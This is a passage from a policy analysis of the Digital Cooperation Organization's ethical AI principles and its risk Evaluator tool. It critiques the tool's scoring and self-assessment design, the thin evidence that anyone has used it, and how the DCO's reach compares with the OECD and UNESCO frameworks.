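Averaging severity and likelihood separately also removes the link between each harm's severity and its likelihood. A category with a critical but rare harm (severity 5, likelihood 1) and a trivial but almost certain one (1 and 5) gets the same score as a category with a critical and almost certain harm (5 and 5) and a trivial and rare one (1 and 1). Both average 3 for severity and 3 for likelihood and score 9, even though only the second contains a harm that needs urgent action.

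The "Not Applicable" option adds to the problem. The software probably leaves these answers out of the average. If so, marking the three trivial risks in the first example as not applicable raises the score from 4 to 25, while marking only the serious risk as not applicable lowers it to 1. It can be hard to tell a "rare and minimal" risk from one that is "not applicable", yet the user's choice between them can move a category from medium to high.

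The DCO rates the categories separately because, in its words, "excellence in one area cannot compensate for deficiencies in another". Within a category, however, averaging lets strengths offset weaknesses. For example, good records of who is responsible for a system can offset the lack of any human able to stop it, because both belong to the accountability category.

There is no agreed solution to this. Ziosi and colleagues say it is an open problem whether one unacceptable risk should make the total risk unacceptable, and they note that combining risks can always lose information. The DCO could easily reduce that loss by showing the highest individual score next to the average. The recommendations may already help a little. Sharp told the IGF audience that they would depend on "the specific way that the questions were answered", so an alarming answer might still produce specific advice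 in a category rated medium. In the user guide, however, the DCO describes the advice mainly as scaling with the risk level.

### Users grade themselves

The user guide does not mention a reviewer who checks the answers, or a step where users submit evidence or explain their ratings. The quality of the result therefore depends on how much users know and how honest they are.

*The Amplifier Effect* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity self-assessments, summarizes earlier research on why people rate themselves too favorably. They prefer answers that reflect well on their organization. Those who know least are often the least aware of what they are missing. People also become more optimistic when a favorable answer saves them work. Favorable answers save work in the Evaluator because a low risk rating brings lighter recommendations and a full reassessment every 18 months instead of every six.

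On the other hand, the first of these biases is strongest when an assessment is legally required. A company that fills in the Evaluator voluntarily, for its own use, gains little by fooling itself, so its rating is more trustworthy than one used as a certificate would be. If a government required a good rating to win a contract, the company would have more to gain from a biased assessment.

Lack of knowledge is harder to fix. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many people who work with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. The finding comes from 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Riehle, summarizing the report in the legal journal *eucrim*, notes its conclusion that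 self-assessments are often insufficient because people lack knowledge and organizations may do only the minimum.

Two papers describe stricter methods. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) also began with written answers, but added interviews and compared the answers with internal documents. This requires outside staff and a lot of time. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors record their assumptions, reasons, possible biases and quality of evidence for each estimate. This requires little more than a text box, which the DCO could add without making the tool much harder to use.

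Users tell the DCO how many people their system could affect, but neither this number nor the country affects the score. A system that screens 50 job applicants therefore gets the same rating as one that decides benefits for a whole country if their users otherwise give the same answers. The question about sensitive decisions captures part of this difference, and other questions may too.

### What the simplicity buys

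A government office or small company with no AI ethicist can complete the Evaluator without outside help. The Access Partnership page says the tool cuts risk reviews "from weeks to hours", but gives no evidence, and a faster review is better only if it finds the same problems. Still, many users in the member states would probably do no review at all without the tool. The same interviews that cast doubt on self-assessment also support this argument, since people who do not know where to begin can use a list of questions.

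The separate scores are another strength, because a single total would let a low environmental risk cancel out a serious privacy problem. The radar chart shows both. A team that repeats the questionnaire every few months can also see whether its ratings have changed. This is more reliable than comparing organizations, because the same people are applying the same standards.

Leaving out national law was a reasonable choice for a tool that serves 16 countries. The DCO tells users to combine its recommendations with local rules and do their own legal analysis. The tool covers only ethical and human rights risks, and the DCO accepts that a system may need separate safety and performance tests. A medical system could therefore rate well on all six axes and still give wrong diagnoses or be illegal to sell.

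The disclaimer on the opening page goes further, with the DCO declining to guarantee that results are accurate, warning users not to treat them as "a definitive measure of AI risks", accepting no liability and advising users to consult experts. This is ordinary legal caution, but it contrasts with what Secretary-General AlYahya said at the launch, where she promised "real, enforceable action" and described the Evaluator as "not just another checklist". Nothing about the tool is enforceable, and whether it is a checklist depends on how people use it, though it is tempting to use it as one. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights for organizations covered by the EU's AI Act, calls reducing such assessments to a simple checklist "inherently dangerous".

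The DCO has since added a more demanding tool, a template for human rights impact assessments, in its June 2026 guidebook for policymakers. It describes the template as complementing the Evaluator. A government could reasonably use the Evaluator's questionnaire to identify systems that need a closer look, then require the full assessment for those. It would have to select systems by what they do and how many people they affect as well as by their scores, or it would miss those whose owners underrated the risks.

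## Who uses the Principles and the Evaluator, and how does their reach compare with the OECD's and UNESCO's?

Sixteen governments have endorsed the Principles. It is much harder to tell whether anyone has acted on them, because the DCO's declarations and announcements contain no figures on the Evaluator's use. Many more governments back the OECD and UNESCO texts, and the OECD keeps far better records of what those governments do.

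### Evidence of use

Endorsement is the best-documented form of uptake. The member states adopted the Principles unanimously, according to the DCO's *Ethical AI* page, and in February 2026 their ministers endorsed a guidebook for putting them into practice. Endorsing a non-binding text required little of the governments, but it means that a civil servant or campaigner in Morocco, for example, can quote a text that the Moroccan government has approved.

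A national law or strategy that cites the Principles would be stronger evidence. The DCO's Kuwait Declaration and its announcement of the guidebook give no example. A citation is most likely in the seven members that had no clear AI roadmap when the DCO surveyed them. Even there, the DCO's influence could be hard to trace unless drafters name their source, because a law that requires transparency and human oversight could reflect UNESCO's influence as much as the DCO's.

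The DCO's launch press release of July 2025, carried by Zawya (2025), reported that delegates from several member states and the private sector had "expressed interest in piloting" the Evaluator, but did not name them. A handful of web and news searches found no later pilot, user count or case study. Pilots may still have taken place, since a ministry can try out a tool without announcing it.

The DCO could settle much of this by publishing the number of completed assessments in each country. It could count them from the details that users enter before they start, without naming any users.

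The DCO publishes figures for other programs. In the Kuwait Declaration, the ministers cite 23 national workshops on the Model Startup Act, over 5,000 women-led small businesses trained, and over $21 million raised by startups. On the Evaluator, they only "welcome the deployment", which may mean only that the tool is online. In its summary of the 2025 annual report, the DCO (2026) says it facilitated $700 million in digital investment commitments but gives no figure for its work on responsible AI. The simplest explanation is that few people had used the Evaluator. It had been online for only about five months when the Council approved the annual report in December 2025, so a low number would not have meant much.

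Changes to AI systems matter most to the people affected and are the hardest to document. A convincing case might be a hospital that added a human check after a high risk rating for accountability and then caught errors it used to miss. The searches found no such case. A lower rating alone would not be enough evidence of improvement, because the users who make the changes also grade the result.

### The follow-up in 2026

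The ministers adopted the Kuwait Declaration on Responsible AI for Global Digital Prosperity on 5 February 2026. Despite the title, most of its 39 paragraphs concern the DCO's usual subjects, such as trade, startups, data and skills. The ministers warn that AI could widen economic divides if "misused or unevenly adopted", and mention bias, discrimination, privacy and security. They do not mention human rights, which were the DCO's justification for the Principles a year earlier.

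In September 2025, Arab News' *Digital Cooperation Organization chief brings latest plans to New York* (2025) reported that the DCO planned to launch an AI treaty at that assembly, with an agreed code of conduct for member states. At the assembly, Bahrain urged negotiations on an international treaty and proposed the DCO as a neutral platform, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Global leaders warn AI is outpacing policy at DCO summit* (2026). Several speakers also wanted enforceable global rules for the most advanced AI. The declaration includes none of this. In it, the ministers only note "with appreciation" an initiative on AI and international collaboration that Bahrain "wishes to explore", which may be what remained of the treaty proposal.

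They did endorse the DCO Ethical AI Guidebook for Policymakers (the Guidebook), several months before it came out. The DCO dates it June 2026 and launched it in Geneva on 8 July, alongside the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Guidebook is the most likely of the DCO's AI ethics products to affect national law. It offers policy options suited to the maturity of a country's AI governance and divides them into soft, medium and hard levers, which presumably run from voluntary guidance to binding law. According to the DCO, it has examples from healthcare, public services and education, and templates for a national AI law, public procurement and human rights impact assessments.

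The procurement template could have an effect sooner than the template for a law, because a ministry can often change its own contract terms, while an AI law usually has to go through a legislature. For example, a health ministry buying a diagnostic system could use the contract to legally require the supplier to name the people responsible for errors and to let doctors override the output.

The DCO also lists a training course on its ethical AI page. In its overview of the initiative, it says it is rolling out a capacity-building program for people with different levels of expertise. Neither page gives enrollment figures.

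The AI-REAL Toolkit (AI Readiness to Empowerment, Adoption, and Leadership) instead helps a government judge how prepared its country is to adopt AI. The DCO's guide to it, *AI-REAL Toolkit* (2025), dates from the same month as the Principles. The DCO later presented the toolkit at a meeting of G20 ministers in Cape Town. It has five pillars, 17 dimensions and 39 performance indicators, according to MEA Tech Watch's *DCO Launches AI-REAL Toolkit to Drive Responsible AI Adoption Globally*. A government answers questions about itself and receives a qualitative evaluation, recommendations and a prioritized list of initiatives. The DCO's *About AI-REAL Toolkit* page stresses that the toolkit does not rank countries.

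By February 2026 the AI-REAL web portal was running in eight member states, which the ministers do not name. This is the clearest figure for the uptake of any of the DCO's AI tools, but it does not measure use of the Evaluator. AI-REAL assesses how prepared a country is to adopt AI, and a well-prepared country can still run a welfare system that discriminates. It is unclear whether all eight governments have finished an assessment or only have access to the portal.

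### How the OECD and UNESCO compare

None of the three texts is legally binding, so the main differences are in how many governments support them and what happens afterwards.

| | DCO Principles | OECD AI Principles | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 2025 | 2019, updated 2024 | 2021 |
| Governments | 16 | About 48 (June 2025) | 193 (at adoption) |
| Monitoring | No duty to report | Regular reports to the OECD Council; OECD.AI Index | Readiness assessments of individual countries |
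| Tools for governments | Guidebook; AI-REAL Toolkit | Policy observatory; AI Policy Toolkit | Readiness Assessment Methodology |
| Tools for AI systems | Evaluator | Catalogue of tools and metrics | Ethical Impact Assessment |

The OECD's 48 consists of its 38 members and the ten non-members that had adopted its text by June 2025, according to the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). UNESCO's 193 is four times as many, but it is weaker evidence of each government's commitment because UNESCO's members adopted their text together, whereas a country outside the OECD has to decide individually to adhere to the OECD's.

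The OECD has the most developed monitoring. When its Council adopted the principles, it instructed a committee to report on their implementation after five years and regularly after that. In its 2024 report, the committee concluded that governments were implementing the principles but that parts of the text needed updating. The OECD was assessing its own work, so the favorable finding calls for some caution, but the report did lead the OECD to revise the principles in May 2024.

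Governments can also look up AI policies from almost 70 countries in the database of the OECD's policy observatory, online since 2020. In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published the technical paper for its OECD.AI Index, which combines many indicators to measure countries' AI capabilities and their progress in implementing the principles. The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit is closer to AI-REAL. It helps ministries map their existing policies, choose priorities and find examples from abroad, and according to the OECD's *AI Policy Toolkit* page, it does not produce scores or rankings.

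These records mostly concern government policy. A new strategy in the database is evidence that officials wrote one, but not that a bank's credit model became fairer. The OECD reaches individual developers more directly through the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, in which organizations that build advanced AI report how they reduce its risks. Like the Evaluator, the framework relies on self-reporting.

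UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology is for countries. Its *Ethical Impact Assessment* is for specific algorithms, which makes it the nearest equivalent to the Evaluator.

The DCO is at a disadvantage partly because its Principles are newer. The OECD published a review of how national policies were implementing its principles in June 2021, 25 months after adopting them. The DCO Principles will be that old in March 2027, around the time the ministers meet in Pakistan to review their four-year agenda. If the DCO has nothing comparable by then, the age of its Principles will explain less of the disadvantage.

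### Which DCO members also follow the other texts?

All 16 DCO members belong to UNESCO. At least two also adhere to the OECD principles: Greece, as an OECD member, and Saudi Arabia, which adopted them in June 2025. Fifteen DCO members are outside the OECD, and only ten OECD non-members worldwide had adopted the principles by then, so at least five DCO members had not. The true number is probably well above five, since not all ten were DCO members.

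Saudi Arabia participates in all three systems. It completed UNESCO's readiness assessment, which UNESCO published in December 2024. In February 2026, Saudi Arabia joined the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 46 countries that works with the OECD to put the OECD principles into practice. Other DCO members may also have completed the UNESCO assessment.

The DCO therefore reaches several governments that have made no commitment to the OECD, but none that UNESCO does not already reach.

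### Capacity, and who holds the pen

At the Guidebook's launch, Secretary-General AlYahya made two arguments for the DCO's work, according to its announcement (DCO, 2026). "The world does not lack principles", she said, because governments already agree that AI must be responsible, trustworthy and inclusive, but they lack the ability to act on this. She also said that "more than half the world's nations are not holding the pen" while others write the rules for AI.

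The argument about capacity has support from outside the DCO. The OECD's *From dialogue to delivery*, published in November 2026 and written by Lucia Russo and three co-authors, describes a year of discussions with governments in Southeast Asia. It concludes that the challenge is "no longer defining principles but making them work in practice". Officials wanted help with choosing priorities, deciding what to do first and coordinating ministries. The views in the paper are the authors' own. None of the DCO's members is in Southeast Asia, but a small government in Africa or the Middle East plausibly has the same problems.

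But if AlYahya is right, the seven Principles are the least necessary part of the DCO's work. A government that had UNESCO's text but did not know how to apply it gained little from a second list. The argument supports the Guidebook and the training course much better than it supports the Principles. The Gambia, which had no AI strategy when the DCO surveyed its members, can probably use a draft law sooner than a database of other countries' policies.

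The argument about power fits the OECD well but UNESCO less well. A group of mostly rich countries wrote the OECD's principles, and outsiders can only accept them. Nearly every country adopted UNESCO's text, though a vote at the end gives a small country less influence than a place among the drafters. The DCO relied on a consultancy to define its principles, and some of its wording closely follows the OECD's. Its members approved the text, but it is unclear how much of it they wrote.

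The DCO may help its members more by getting them heard in international discussions of AI. Its member states have about 800 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's population. AlYahya spoke on a panel in the main program of the UN dialogue in Geneva, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Kuwait assembly by video that the UN would work with the DCO on new AI initiatives. It is unclear whether this gives members such as Djibouti or Bangladesh any influence over the resulting rules.

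### The cost of another framework

Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes global AI governance as "increasingly fragmented and rapidly expanding". Each new framework, including the DCO's, adds to the number that governments and companies have to follow.

The duplication is most obvious in the tools. A DCO member can assess its readiness with AI-REAL or with UNESCO's methodology, and map its policies with the OECD's toolkit. A company can examine the same AI system with the Evaluator or with UNESCO's impact assessment. Each tool has its own questions, so a ministry with two people working on AI could spend months describing its situation to three organizations, using up the capacity that AlYahya says countries lack.

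The DCO's director-general, Hajar El-Haddaoui, told Arab News that members can save money and time by adopting each other's systems on a "plug and play" basis. She was speaking about digital policy in general, but this is one answer to the charge of fragmentation, and it could apply to AI ethics if one member used the Guidebook's templates and others copied the result. It would also help if the DCO published a table showing which UNESCO and OECD questions a completed Evaluator report already covers, so that nobody had to do the work twice.

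### Saudi influence and human rights

A search found no outside criticism of the DCO, perhaps only because the organization gets little attention. The Cyprus Mail (2026), for example, took its report about the Guidebook almost entirely from the DCO's announcement. The concern about Saudi influence therefore comes from the public record, not from any critic's investigation.

The DCO also held the Guidebook's launch in partnership with the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which had issued the press release for the Riyadh Declaration, and the International Center for AI Research and Ethics, a Riyadh institute under UNESCO's auspices. El-Haddaoui presents Saudi systems as models for other members. She cited Absher, the Saudi interior ministry's app for government services, and said Jordan was building a similar platform. This suggests that the good practices the DCO recommends will often be Saudi,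 though it doesn't show that Saudi officials wrote the Guidebook.

Hassan Nasser, the DCO's special envoy for multilateral affairs, comes closest to replying in Arab News' *Right place, time and people for Digital Cooperation Organization* (2026). Nasser writes that Riyadh "still carries stereotypes for many", points to Saudi Arabia's long membership of the UN and other international bodies, and argues that the host country takes on the risk of a new organization while other states shape its direction through yearly presidencies. The point about the presidencies is more relevant, because a country can belong to many international bodies and still dominate one of them. Arab News is not a neutral venue, since it had signed a letter of engagement with the DCO at the Kuwait assembly earlier that month (DCO, *Digital Cooperation Organization concludes 5th General Assembly*, 2026).

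The DCO has not set up a procedure for checking whether its members' own use of AI follows the Principles. This gap matters for human rights, particularly in efforts against misinformation. In the Kuwait Declaration, ministers welcome a campaign against misinformation and praise a ministerial committee on the subject, chaired by Kuwait with Ghana, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia as members. They encourage the committee to work with platforms, the media and civil society, but they do not mention freedom of expression, which is also missing from the Principles. Neither text offers protection to a journalist whose article a government labels as misinformation.
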